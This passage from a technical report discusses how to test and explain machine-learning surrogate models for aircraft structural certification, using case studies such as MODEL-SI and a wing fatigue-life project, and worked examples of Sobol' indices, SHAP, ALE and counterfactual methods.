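All of these uses belong to development. The uncertainty intervals in step 10, which a certifier would probably care about most, do not depend on the ranking. The ranking can also mislead engineers about safety because it is based on the average error over the whole test set. An input that matters only at a few stringers may rank near the bottom, and engineers who follow the ranking could overlook the rare errors they most need to find.

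Each interval should contain the simulator's value 95% of the time, and the simplest version did so in about 95% of cases on unseen data. Lacasa and colleagues also calculate intervals that vary with the reserve factor or with a single input, giving 28 for each prediction. They call keeping only the range where all 28 overlap the "most conservative approach", but that range can be no wider than the narrowest interval, so it may contain the simulator's value less than 95% of the time.

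Relying on the overlap is backwards. Suppose one interval for the panel runs from 0.98 to 1.08 and another from 1.00 to 1.05. The overlap, 1.00 to 1.05, excludes the values below 1.00 at which the panel would fail. If the 28 intervals missed independently, the overlap would contain the simulator's value only 24% of the time. Real misses tend to coincide, so the true figure would be higher, but the overlap can never contain the value more often than the worst single interval does. A cautious engineer would take the lowest of the lower bounds, here 0.98.

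### Fatigue life at 38 places in a wing

Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, applied many of the same checks to fatigue-life predictions for the wing of a tactical aircraft. Fatigue life here means the number of flights before a detectable crack forms. Their data covered 38 places in the wing, seven missions, and four values for how much a hole or notch magnifies local stress.

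A single network learned the whole problem poorly, and the team expected it to be hard to interpret. They therefore divided the calculation at the points where fatigue engineers already divide it. One group of models predicts stresses from flight parameters such as airspeed and fuel weight. Two networks then predict the damage, one for the large stress cycle between ground and air on every flight and the other for gusts and manoeuvres. A standard formula, Miner's rule, converts the damage over n flights into a life:

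life = n / (damage from ground–air cycles + damage from gusts and manoeuvres)

If 1,000 flights use up 2% of a part's capacity through the ground–air cycle and 0.5% through gusts and manoeuvres, its life is 1,000 / 0.025, or 40,000 flights.

The project used no post-hoc explanation, but the model's structure lets an engineer compare the predicted stresses with the simulator's before they enter the damage networks. In flight, the average stress errors were about 1% or less. The two kinds of damage had average errors of 8% and 9%, and their largest errors were 81% and 202%. The large errors therefore arise after the stress prediction, although some may be small stress errors that grow at that stage, since damage rises steeply with stress.

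For parts that last between 1,000 and a million flights, the predictions were off by 4% on average and 18% at worst. For longer-lasting parts, one error reached 425%, but a part that lasts more than a million flights poses little danger even if the prediction is far too high.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, partly because the test set had only 121 cases. Ladrón and colleagues also report the size of each error but not its direction, so readers cannot tell how many predicted lives were too long, which is the unsafe kind of error. They leave methods that penalise unsafe errors to future work.

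They also checked how far the test cases lay from the training data. Three were too close and eight were isolated, so about 91% passed. The team judged this adequate, but Lacasa and colleagues require at least 95%. The average error was 0.8% for the three close cases and 10% for the eight isolated ones, so the choice of test cases can change the apparent accuracy considerably.

One mission had larger stress errors than the others. Plots of the inputs showed that its altitudes and masses were unusual, so the team found a plausible cause without using an explanation method.

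### Low test error and a wrong pattern

EASA commissioned the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) to study how AI models might support certification of electric aircraft that take off vertically. The project, MODEL-SI, built a surrogate for the forces on a small aircraft with five propellers. The surrogate takes eight inputs (the airspeed, two airflow angles and the speed of each propeller) and predicts each propeller's thrust and torque.

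The team chose a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of the fixed values in an ordinary network. Each run draws new weights and gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers measures uncertainty. The team trained the network on about 2,000 quick simulations and then adjusted it with 64 slower, more detailed ones.

The error on the test set was low, but *Machine Learning models* (Vaiuso, 2024) reports that when the team checked predictions by hand, every model they had trained failed in some flow conditions. Inputs in the detailed simulations were strongly correlated, and the networks had learned incorrect patterns from them. The data analysis in ZHAW's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024) shows that the front-right and rear-right propellers often turned at nearly the same speed.

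Suppose the front and rear propellers always turned at the same speed in the training and test data. A network could then predict the front propeller's thrust from the rear propeller's speed without lowering its test score. If the front propeller stopped in flight while the rear one kept turning, that network would still predict thrust at the front.

The team added 52 detailed simulations, chosen with the help of the network's uncertainty estimates, and 888 synthetic points, some with stopped propellers. The final model passed the team's tests. Its average error was 1.8% in Vaiuso's June 2024 slides and 3.06% in ZHAW's November slides, where it was measured with five different splits of the data.

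The team reserved 15% of the 1,004 points in the final dataset for testing. If they chose these at random, only about 17 of the 150 test points came from simulations. The rest came from procedures such as interpolation. ZHAW's *Case Study Training Material* (2024), which describes the project's software, lists model-based predictions as a way to create new examples. Testing a network on such points measures its agreement with another approximation, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the simulator.

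Explanation had almost no role in the project. In its November slides, ZHAW lists "Explainability difficult with black box" as a challenge, warns that error measures on a test set are not always reliable, and calls for manual checks. It adds that the network's uncertainty may not rise where its errors do. In *Lesson Learned*, Apicella, Coretti and colleagues (2024) recommend a "physical" check, in which engineers compare the network with operational tests.

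Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Guidance with AI*, compared the project's needs with EASA's accepted methods for showing that such an aircraft is free of dangerous vibration. They concluded that "Everything is gap!" because none of those methods require information about the use of machine learning. They recommend tests of stability, robustness and uncertainty. Explanation appears mainly in a list of process requirements, one of which is that developers define which outputs need explaining, how and when.

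People in the industry had similar priorities. About 70 attended the project's first workshop, and *Report on the Stakeholder Workshops* (Righi and Pedrioli, 2024) lists their main questions: how to validate the models, whether the models could extrapolate, how to handle their randomness, and whether a regulator might accept one with limited flight-test data. Explainability is not on the list. All of these documents give ZHAW's views, which EASA does not necessarily share.

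### Where the number 299 comes from

An applicant who wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that unsafe errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases first has to define an unsafe error. In the Airbus results, the network overstated reserve factors about as often as it understated them, so counting every overstatement as unsafe would put the error rate far above 1%. The applicant might instead count only overstatements above 0.05 and add a margin of 0.05 to the design.

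If the true rate of unsafe errors were exactly 1%, each random test point would have a 99% chance of being free of one. The chance that n independent points are all free of one would be 0.99ⁿ. The applicant needs this chance to be at most 5%, so that a clean result would be unlikely if the network were that bad:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The smallest whole number that works is 299.

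If the applicant wants to allow one unsafe error, it needs 473 points. It has to choose the plan before testing, because repeatedly extending a failed test until it passes gives a bad network extra chances to pass. A limit of 0.1% with no errors allowed requires 2,995 points.

A network that meets the requirement can easily fail a test that allows no unsafe errors in 299 points. If its true unsafe error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. An applicant with a moderately good network would do better to plan a larger test that tolerates a few errors.

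This calculation doesn't depend on the amount of training data. A surrogate that researchers in Ghent trained on 12,000 simulated missions would need the same 299 unseen missions as one trained on 600.

The test points must be independent, though, which weakens the evidence from the fatigue project. Even if none of its 121 test cases had an unsafe error, they would support a limit of only 2.4%. Many of those cases share a mission and a place in the wing and differ only in the stress concentration. If each of the 38 places counts as one independent case, the limit rises to 7.6%. By the same formula, 17 actual simulations in the MODEL-SI test set could support a limit of about 16% at best.

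The Airbus test set, by contrast, has about a million points, enough to examine parts of the fuselage separately. Lacasa and colleagues divide the data into about 800 categories by location and other non-numerical inputs, and 299 points in each would require roughly 240,000 in total. But the points are not spread evenly, so some categories may have too few.

A Bayesian network's answer varies from run to run, so a prediction close to the limit can pass on one run and fail on the next. The applicant therefore has to fix the random numbers or average a set number of runs, and then test the network in exactly the form engineers will use.

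### What a clean test leaves uncovered

The calculation assumes that the test points are a random sample of the cases the surrogate will be used on. A sizing program breaks this assumption because it tends to select designs whose reserve factors the network overestimates.

Suppose the panel network always overstates the reserve factor by 0.07 in a small region of load combinations that contains 0.1% of the test distribution. A random test of 299 points has a 74% chance of missing the region entirely, and the applicant's claim would still be true, since 0.1% is less than 1%. But if the sizing program moves the designs towards the region until a fifth of the final panels lie inside it, those panels' reserve factors will all be wrong in the unsafe direction.

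More random testing is a slow remedy. Engineers need 2,995 points for a 95% chance of hitting that region at least once. If the region contains one case in a million, they need about three million points for the same chance, which would take nearly six years at one minute per simulation.

Searching in the right place takes much less work, but it requires some idea of where the network is likely to fail. In a modest example from MODEL-SI, ZHAW used clustering, which groups similar results, to look for dangerous conditions in the aircraft simulations. ZHAW found that structural loads rose at a particular aircraft mass, probably because of resonance. An engineer who knows this can run extra tests around that mass.

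An explanation of a surrogate can direct tests in the same way. If the panel network relies heavily on compression when it predicts shear failure, engineers can simulate cases with high shear and low compression. They should report these cases separately from the 299, because the new cases were not chosen at random. Engineers cannot use errors in deliberately difficult cases to estimate how common such errors are, and finding no errors in those cases does not make up for a small random sample.

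### Whether explanations can help to certify a surrogate

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) draws on 15 interviews with experts in explainable AI (XAI) and certification. The experts expected explanations to help developers find biases and failures but to have limited impact on certification. Certification depends on correct and comprehensive information, and current explanation methods do not guarantee either.

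The aircraft projects mostly fit that expectation. Lacasa and colleagues use explanation to guide development, then quantify the uncertainty without it. Ladrón and colleagues call their pipeline certifiable although it has no post-hoc explanation. But these are researchers' proposals for certification. None of the three papers and slide sets that propose tests reports that an authority has accepted a surrogate on that basis. Fifteen interviews also record people's expectations, which may change as methods improve.

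The concern about correctness is weaker for surrogates than for most AI systems, because engineers can check a surrogate's explanations against the simulator. There is no comparable reference for which features of a photograph should matter to an image classifier. For the panel, an engineer can change the shear load in the simulator and see how the result changes. If an explanation attributes a prediction to compression but the simulator's result barely changes with compression, either the explanation or the network is wrong, and further checks on the network can establish which.

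The concern about completeness is harder to answer, but it matters less when the explanation counts against the surrogate. One verified explanation can prove that a network has a faulty region, although no number of sensible explanations can prove that it has none. In MODEL-SI, an explanation that traced the front propeller's thrust to the rear propeller's speed would have given a certifier good reason to distrust the low test error. The interviewed experts seem right that explanations cannot establish a low error rate, but a certifier could use them to challenge an applicant's claim.

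*Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners* (January 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that explanations could become a route to certification if engineers check them against physics. The idea is attractive for surrogates because engineers know a great deal about how loads, stresses and failures relate.

A check against physics must involve more than judging whether an explanation sounds reasonable. The air behind one propeller can affect another, so an aerodynamics expert might accept that the rear propeller influences the front one. To find out whether the influence is as large as the network's predictions imply, the expert would need new simulations in which the two speeds are set independently.

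In a similar case from ZHAW's slides, the flight model with the neural network needed higher propeller speeds for the same thrust than the simpler model did. The slides suggest that the difference comes from the airflow between rotors and wing, which the simpler model leaves out. That is plausible, but an error in the network could produce the same difference.

An explanation can match the physics perfectly even when the network's predictions are dangerously wrong. If the panel network overstated every reserve factor by exactly 0.07, a change in any load would still change its prediction by the same amount as the simulator's. An explanation of how each load affects the result would therefore be correct for both. Only a direct comparison of their outputs would reveal that the network returns 1.03 where the simulator gives 0.96.

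Combining explanations with tests could extend a test result to similar, untested cases. Suppose a test finds an error of 0.01 for one load case, and engineers can prove that the network's response to shear never differs from the simulator's by more than 0.002 per megapascal. If the shear changes by 10 megapascals and nothing else changes, the error can grow by at most 0.02, to 0.03.

This would be a route to certification, but the proof has to hold everywhere between the two points. Comparing explanations at a sample of points is a form of testing, so engineers would again need 299 random points without a disagreement to claim with 95% confidence that the responses agree in more than 99% of cases. Sudden jumps, such as a switch from one buckling shape to another, would invalidate the bound. With 26 inputs, most load cases also lie far from any tested one. The approach therefore suits a smooth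 surrogate with a few inputs much better than it suits the panel network.

The fatigue project suggests using physics more practically, by predicting stresses first and then damage, so that engineers have an extra quantity to test. Damage errors still reached 202%, but this structure helped to locate them. An applicant who wants a certifier to give weight to physical reasoning could build the surrogate this way from the start, as long as every intermediate quantity has a reference value.

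### Claims that need an explanation

A test on held-out runs can support claims about how often a surrogate is wrong and by how much, but not about why it produces its results, especially when the test cases share the correlations of the training data. The table lists claims about these reasons that an applicant might make. For each claim, the explanation identifies a possible reason, which engineers then need to confirm with a purpose-built test.

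| Claim | Why held-out tests cannot support it | What an explanation can add | How engineers can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network predicts shear failure from shear, and not from the compression that usually comes with it | The two loads rise and fall together in the test cases | Which load the network uses | Change one load at a time in both the network and the simulator |
| A large error came from a gap in the training data | The test gives the size of the error but no cause | Which inputs make the case unusual | Add simulations in the gap, retrain, and see whether the error shrinks |
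| Leaving out an input was reasonable | The score may stay high only because another input stands in for it | Whether the network depends on a substitute | Vary the omitted input alone in the simulator |
| Engineers searched for rare faults in sensible places | A random sample gives no reason to prefer one region | Which combinations of loads drive the predictions | Compare the errors found there with those in other regions |

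The claim about omitted inputs arises in the fatigue project, whose flight-stress network uses six of the 12 flight parameters and the location in the wing. Ladrón and colleagues give physical reasons for their choice, such as that lift grows with the square of airspeed. A certifier could reasonably ask what happens on a mission where an omitted parameter, such as the position of the centre of gravity, changes while the others stay the same.

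Held-out tests and explanations of the network cannsupport a claim that the simulator is right. For one flight condition in MODEL-SI, the vortex-based solver that supplied the detailed training data gave a front-propeller thrust of 22.7 newtons. Three flow simulations that required more computation gave between 24.9 and 27.6 newtons, so the solver's value was 9% to 18% lower. A surrogate could match its training simulator to within 3%, depend on all the right inputs, and still differ from the real propeller's thrust by much more than that. The applicant has to measure the real thrust to support a claim about it.

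## Choosing a surrogate and an explanation method that suit the problem

An applicant who wants to show that the panel network predicts shear failure from the shear load needs an explanation method that can separate the effects of shear and compression when the two loads rise and fall together. Several popular methods can't do this. The right method depends on the question and the data, and part of the difficulty disappears if engineers can interpret the surrogate directly.

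### Readable or opaque

A sparse polynomial keeps only the terms that matter. A fitting procedure that penalises every extra term might keep 15 of the 378 coefficients in a full quadratic for the panel. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the simulator's results. An additive model is a sum of one curve per input, so an engineer can look at 26 plots instead of a formula.

A readable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to verify that the two match. An engineer can check that the reserve factor falls as shear grows, and an investigator can recalculate a result decades later with a spreadsheet. Palar and colleagues advise using the simpler model whenever it performs about as well as the complex one.

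A rigid formula often misses jumps and interactions, and the applicant has to cover the extra error with a larger margin, which adds weight to every panel. An inaccurate formula also misrepresents the relationship, even if it is easy to understand.

Readable models can need analysis too. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, study a river model that fits on one line:

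water level = Zv + [Q / (B × Ks × √((Zm − Zv) / L))]^(3/5)

Q is the year's highest flow, Ks a friction coefficient, B and L the river's width and length, and Zm and Zv the upstream and downstream levels. The equation shows that more flow raises the water, but not which input most often sends the river over a dyke, because that also depends on how much each input varies.

Accuracy rankings from other projects are a poor guide. Palar and colleagues cite an antenna design with 13 inputs in which a random forest, a tree ensemble with stepped output, was more accurate than Gaussian processes, although smooth models usually suit physics better. The applicant should train a readable and an opaque model on the same runs and compare their unsafe errors near a reserve factor of 1. The opaque model's accuracy may be hard to match. Saves and colleagues trained an opaque surrogate on 300 simulations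 of DRAGON, a concept for a hybrid-electric airliner, and it had a typical error of 1.42% in fuel mass on 700 unseen runs.

A team can also fit a formula and then train a network only on the formula's errors. If the software caps the network's correction at 0.03, the rest of each prediction comes from the formula.

### Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices measure how much of the output's variation comes from each input over its whole range. Take two independent inputs, each equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and this function:

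y = x1 + 2·x1·x2

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that the input accounts for by itself:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

To calculate S_i, we fix x_i, average y over the other inputs, and divide the variance of that average as x_i changes by Var(y). Here x1 has a variance of 1/3 and the product term has a variance of 4/9. The two terms are uncorrelated, so Var(y) is 7/9. For a fixed x1, the average of y is x1, so S_1 = (1/3) / (7/9) = 3/7. For a fixed x2, the average of y is always 0 because x1 averages 0, so S_2 = 0.

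The total index also counts every interaction that involves the input:

T_i = E[Var(y | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(y)

With x1 fixed, y varies with x2 and has variance 4·x1²/3. Averaged over x1, this is 4/9, so T_2 = (4/9) / (7/9) = 4/7. The same calculation gives T_1 = 1.

In a report that listed only first-order indices, x2 would score zero, so a designer might fix it at any convenient value. Yet when x1 is 1, moving x2 from −1 to 1 changes y from −1 to 3. An input that only amplifies another load behaves this way.

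First-order indices are still useful for choosing the surrogate. With independent inputs, their sum is the largest share of the variance that an additive model can explain. Here the sum is 3/7, or 43%, so an additive model would be a poor choice. If the sum were 0.98 for the panel, an additive model would be worth trying, although the unexplained 2% could include the unsafe errors.

The total indices add up to 11/7 because each one includes the full interaction between the two inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) calls this redundant information, which Shapley effects avoid.

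### Shapley values, Shapley effects and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Let the members join one at a time and record how much each adds on arrival. A member's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(members before i, plus i) − v(members before i)]

The function v gives the earnings of any group. In an explanation, the group's members are inputs, and the choice of v determines what the result measures.

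For Shapley effects, v is the share of the variance that a group of inputs explains together. In the example, x1 contributes 3/7 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 5/7. For x2 the contributions are 0 and 4/7, which average to 2/7. The effects always add up to 1.

SHAP applies the same rule to a single prediction. Here v is the average prediction when the inputs in the group have their actual values and the others vary. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, the output is −0.3, while the overall average is 0.

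| Inputs at their actual values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x1 only | 0.5 |
| x2 only | 0 |
| Both | −0.3 |

x1 adds 0.5 if it is included first and −0.3 if second, so its SHAP value is the mean, 0.1. x2 adds 0 if first and −0.8 if second, so its SHAP value is −0.4. The two values sum to −0.3, the full difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For a panel, SHAP values would show how much each load moved the prediction from the average reserve factor to 1.03.

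The result depends on the background, which is the set of cases included in the average. If engineers average only over designs where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the reference prediction becomes 1, and the SHAP values change to 0 for x1 and −1.3 for x2, even though the function and the case are the same. Saves and colleagues therefore insist that analysts report the background with every SHAP result.

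An exact calculation for the panel would need about 67 million groups of inputs per prediction, so analysts use approximations. KernelSHAP, the best known, samples some of the groups and estimates the Shapley values by regression. For Shapley effects, analysts can sample random orders of the inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) recommends using as many orders as possible, with only three samples for each variance. With 10,000 orders and 26 inputs, that takes roughly 750,000 predictions, which is practical for a network but not for a finite-element program.

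### Curves, counterfactuals and other local methods

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes:

PD_i(z) = E[f(z, other inputs)]

In the example, the partial dependence plot for x2 is a flat line at zero because it averages individual curves, called ICE curves, whose opposite slopes cancel. With x1 at 0.5, the output rises from −0.5 to 1.5 as x2 increases, and with x1 at −0.5, it falls from 0.5 to −1.5. An analyst who plots partial dependence should draw the ICE curves behind the average.

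Accumulated local effects (ALE) build the curve from small steps. At each value z, the method averages the slope over only those cases where the input really is near z, then adds up the slopes:

ALE_i(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_i | x_i = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the bottom of the input's range to x, and the constant centres the curve on zero. ALE helps with correlated inputs but not with cancelling interactions, so the ALE curve for x2 is also flat.

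A counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that would produce a chosen result. A search program looks for the new input x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ × (gap between f(x′) and the target)

where λ sets how firmly the program insists on the target. If an output below 0 meant failure, the example case at −0.3 would need x2 to rise from −0.8 to −0.5, or x1 to fall from 0.5 to 0. The shorter route uses x2, the input whose first-order index is zero.

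For a panel predicted at 0.96, a designer could search for the smallest increase in thickness that raises the prediction to 1. The search must hold the loads fixed, since the designer can't change them, and exclude shapes that can't be manufactured. Like the sizing program, it favours designs for which the surrogate's prediction is too high, so engineers should check the resulting design in the simulator.

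Three other local methods often appear in applicants' reports:

- LIME samples points around a case and fits a simple model to the surrogate's predictions there, giving nearby points more weight. Its answer depends on how widely the analyst samples.
- Integrated gradients add up the surrogate's slope along a straight line from a baseline x⁰ to the case: IG_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line). With a baseline of zero, the example again gives 0.1 and −0.4.
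- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the result whatever values the others take. For a panel, it might prove that the predicted reserve factor stays above 1 as long as shear and thickness keep their present values.

Abductive explanations look attractive for certification because they are derived by logic instead of sampling. However, they require a lot of computation for large models, and their guarantee covers only the surrogate.

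### Correlated inputs

When engineers choose simulator runs with a space-filling scheme, the inputs are independent. Loads from real manoeuvres depend on one another, so most of the methods above need care when applied to them.

A partial dependence plot pairs each value of shear with every value of compression in the data. Some of those pairs never occur in flight, so the curve partly reflects the network's extrapolation beyond its training data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of this problem by changing shear only slightly from cases that do occur.

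When inputs are correlated, Sobol' indices are no longer shares of the variance. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give an example in which the output is the sum of three inputs with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The input with the smallest standard deviation has a correlation of 0.75 with each of the others, which have a correlation of 0.15 with each other. Its first-order index is 0.95 and its total index is 0.0004. Both are correct, because this input predicts the sum well on its own through its correlation with the other two, but adds almost no information once those two are known.

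Shapley effects still add up to 1 in this case, but they rank the small input first.

| Standard deviation of the input | Shapley effect | Output variance after cutting this input's standard deviation by 20% (2.06 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 1.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.60 |

A manufacturer who followed the Shapley ranking would tighten the tolerance that helps least. Reducing each tolerance in turn and recalculating the variance, as in the table, is a safer way to choose which one to tighten.

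Correlation can even make an input seem important when the model doesn't use it. In an example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, an input that does not appear in the equation gets a larger share of the importance as its correlation with a real input strengthens. The conditional version of SHAP, which lets the other inputs vary only in ways that fit the known ones, has the same problem.

Suppose a network's output equals the shear load, shear and compression have a correlation of 0.9, and both are one unit above average. If the analyst fixes only compression, the expected shear is 0.9 units above average, so conditional SHAP gives compression a share of 0.45 and shear 0.55. The version that changes each input independently gives compression 0 and shear 1, which matches the network's use of shear alone.

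Palar and colleagues recommend Shapley effects and a conditional KernelSHAP for correlated inputs. These methods suit an engineer who wants to know which loads accompany low reserve factors, but they are the wrong tools for supporting the applicant's claim that the network ignores compression. The version of KernelSHAP that treats inputs as independent can support that claim, but it also evaluates the network on load combinations absent from the training data. The best remedy is to simulate some of those combinations and add them to the training data. If that is impossible, the analyst can treat shear and compression as one input, but then cannot separate their effects.

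### Categories and inputs that exist only sometimes

Slope-based methods, such as integrated gradients and standard ALE, fail for an input like the choice of alloy, because there is no small step from one alloy to another.

Sobol' indices can be used for categories, although Palar and colleagues also rule them out. The first-order formula needs only the average output for each category, which can be calculated without putting the categories in order. If half the panels use an alloy with an average reserve factor of 1.2 and half use one with an average of 1.4, the variance of the averages is 0.01. If the total variance is 0.04, the index for the choice of alloy is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

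One-hot encoding, which many programs use to turn a category into a set of yes-or-no columns, causes more trouble. It would turn DRAGON's 17 possible electrical architectures into 17 columns. An explanation program that treats each column as a separate input will test aircraft with two architectures at once, or none. The analyst should make the program treat all 17 columns as a single input.

Importance scores may also treat categories differently from numbers. Saves and colleagues measure how much the partial dependence curve varies for numerical inputs, but for categories they use a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest averages. With two equally common categories, the standard deviation is half the gap, so this rule makes the category look half as important as it should. The choice of architecture did rank notably lower by partial dependence than by SHAP. Saves and colleagues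 trust SHAP more because it uses one formula for every input. Using the ordinary standard deviation for categories as well is another solution.

A category can also combine several changes. DRAGON's two engine layouts differ in the position of the turboshaft engines, the type of tail and the proportions of the fin. A SHAP value for the layout combines the effects of all three, and separating them requires new simulations.

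Hierarchical inputs exist only when another input has a certain value. Stringer spacing, for example, exists only for panels with stringers. Palar and colleagues know of no explanation method that handles such inputs properly. Until one exists, analysts can explain each type of design separately and treat the choice between types as a categorical input.

### Stress fields and time histories

Every formula so far is for a surrogate that outputs one number. A surrogate may instead predict the stress at 10,000 points on a panel, or at every moment of a landing.

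Explaining each point separately gives 10,000 charts and ignores the links between neighbouring points. It can also mislead. If a change in damping only delays a stress peak by half a second, the attributions will be large and negative at the old time and large and positive at the new one, even though the peak is no higher. Averaging over time, by contrast, almost erases a brief peak.

When a decision depends on one number, such as the highest stress, the analyst should explain that number. When the whole field matters, principal component analysis can reduce it to a few typical shapes, and the analyst can explain how much of each shape the surrogate predicts. The analyst can then add up the SHAP values for the shapes to get the attribution at any point. This does not work for the maximum, because its location can jump, so the analyst has to calculate its attribution directly.

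If a surrogate predicts each moment of a time history from the one before, its errors can build up. An explanation of the last few seconds may then mostly describe accumulated error.

### Rare failures

Ordinary indices describe variation over the whole range, most of which is safe. To study failure, analysts replace the output with 1 if the design fails and 0 if it doesn't. For a group of inputs A and an overall failure probability p, the target index is

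Var(P(failure | inputs in A)) / [p(1 − p)]

Averaging its increases over all orders of arrival gives target Shapley effects.

Replacing a continuous output with whether it exceeds a limit can completely change the results of a sensitivity analysis. Il Idrissi and colleagues add three independent inputs, which do not interact in a sum. When the output becomes whether the sum exceeds a limit, strong interactions appear if the limit is rarely exceeded, because failure usually requires several inputs to be high together. First-order indices, which measure the effect of each input alone, then miss most of the inputs' influence on failure.

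In the flood model, the river tops the dyke in 0.45% of cases. Earlier studies found that the flow and the downstream level had the most influence on the water level. For flooding, however, the flow accounts for 24% of the influence, the friction coefficient for 23% and the downstream level for 17%.

The other three inputs get about 12% each, which Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute to interactions. That is hard to believe for the river's length, which varies by only 0.2% either way and so changes a depth of 4.5 metres by about 3 millimetres. The estimation method is a more likely cause. It compares each case with its nearest neighbours and treats them as if they matched exactly on the inputs held fixed. In several dimensions the neighbours are not that close, so an irrelevant input can be credited with the effects of differences in the other inputs.

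The flood study used 200,000 cases, of which about 900 were floods. At that rate, a set of 300 simulator runs would contain one or two floods. Analysts therefore have to calculate target effects on a surrogate, and the results are accurate only if the surrogate is accurate near the limit. Adaptive sampling can improve that accuracy by adding simulator runs where a Gaussian process's prediction of which side of the limit a case falls on is most uncertain.

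### Putting an interval on an attribution

An attribution of −0.12 for shear looks exact, but a different set of training runs would have given a different number. The bootstrap estimates how different:

1. Draw a new set of training runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats.
2. Retrain the surrogate on it.
3. Recalculate the attribution.
4. Repeat at least 100 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

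Retraining the surrogate is essential because resampling only the cases used to calculate the attribution produces an interval that leaves out the uncertainty in the surrogate.

Saves and colleagues followed this procedure with 100 repeats for DRAGON. They used KernelSHAP because exact SHAP took about 1.2 hours per repeat and would have taken five days in all. They also removed duplicate runs from each sample, which left about 190 of the 300. Removing duplicates would make the interval for a simple average about a quarter too narrow. The effect on SHAP is harder to predict because each surrogate is also trained on less data.

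An applicant who claims that shear matters more than compression should calculate the interval for the difference between the two attributions, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one load had the larger attribution in nearly every repeat.

A Gaussian process offers another way, because it represents many possible functions that fit the same runs. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque draw 300 such functions and calculate the Shapley effects for each. They also resample the evaluations within each function, which lets them divide the uncertainty in two:

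variance of the attribution = part from the surrogate + part from sampling

Splitting the uncertainty by source shows how to narrow the interval. With only 10 training runs, most of the uncertainty came from the surrogate, so more simulator runs would be needed. With 200 runs on a standard test function, the surrogate contributed little uncertainty, and evaluating it more times was enough.

An analyst cannot tell from either interval whether a method is consistently wrong. The flood study's results varied little over 300 repetitions, but that does not rule out a consistent error. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque found that when two inputs had a correlation of 0.99, the true total indices of both lay outside the full range of the bootstrap results. Before trusting an interval, an analyst should try the method on a simple function with a known answer and similar correlations. Adding an input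 that has no effect and checking how much importance the method assigns to it also helps.

### From question to method

| Question | Data | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an additive model replace the network? | Independent inputs | Sum of the first-order Sobol' indices | A high sum can hide rare unsafe errors |
| Which inputs can we fix at one value? | Independent inputs | Total Sobol' indices close to zero | First-order indices miss interactions |
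| How does the variation divide among the inputs? | Correlated inputs | Shapley effects | An unused input can get credit |
| Which tolerance should we tighten? | Correlated inputs | Reduce each one in turn and recalculate the variance | Shapley effects can rank the least useful one first |
| Why is this prediction 1.03? | Independent inputs | SHAP, with the background stated | Another background gives other values |
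| Does the network use shear or compression? | Correlated inputs | SHAP with each load changed independently, plus new simulations | Conditional SHAP divides credit between them |
| How does the reserve factor change as a load grows? | Independent inputs | Partial dependence with ICE curves | The average alone can be flat |
| How does the reserve factor change as a load grows? | Correlated inputs | ALE | Interactions can cancel out |
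| What is the smallest change that brings this panel to 1? | Known limits on what designers can change | Counterfactual, rerun in the simulator | The search exploits the surrogate's errors |
| How much does the alloy or layout matter? | Categories | Sobol' indices or SHAP, with each category as one input | One-hot columns create impossible designs |
| What matters when some inputs exist only in some designs? | Hierarchical inputs | A separate explanation for each type of design | Comparisons between types stay rough |
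| What drives a stress field or time history? | Many linked outputs | Explain the number the decision uses, or a few typical shapes | Averages hide peaks |
| Which inputs cause failure? | Few failures in the data | Target Shapley effects on a surrogate refined near the limit | Irrelevant inputs can get credit from poor estimates |

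## Checking an explanation against the surrogate and the simulator

Even a well-chosen method can produce a wrong explanation. The attributions may not match what the surrogate computes, or they may match it while the surrogate misrepresents the physics. Researchers have published dozens of scores for evaluating explanations, but nearly all detect only a mismatch with the surrogate. Engineers can also check for a mismatch with the physics by running the simulator again.

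### Two surrogates that fit perfectly

Suppose two loads, x1 and x2, act on a part, and the simulator calculates its stress as

stress = 2·x1 + x2

The allowable stress is 1.8. In every training manoeuvre, the two loads, x1 and x2, happened to be equal. Surrogate A learned to predict stress as 3·x1, and surrogate B learned to predict it as 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. Both reproduce the training data exactly and would also score perfectly on held-out runs from the same manoeuvres.

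At (0.5, 0.5), the simulator and both surrogates give a stress of 1.5, so the reserve factor is 1.8/1.5 = 1.2. Because the formulas are linear, each load's contribution relative to zero load is its coefficient times its value.

| | Contribution of x1 at (0.5, 0.5) | Contribution of x2 at (0.5, 0.5) | Reserve factor at (1, 0) | Reserve factor at (0.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
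| Surrogate A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Surrogate B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

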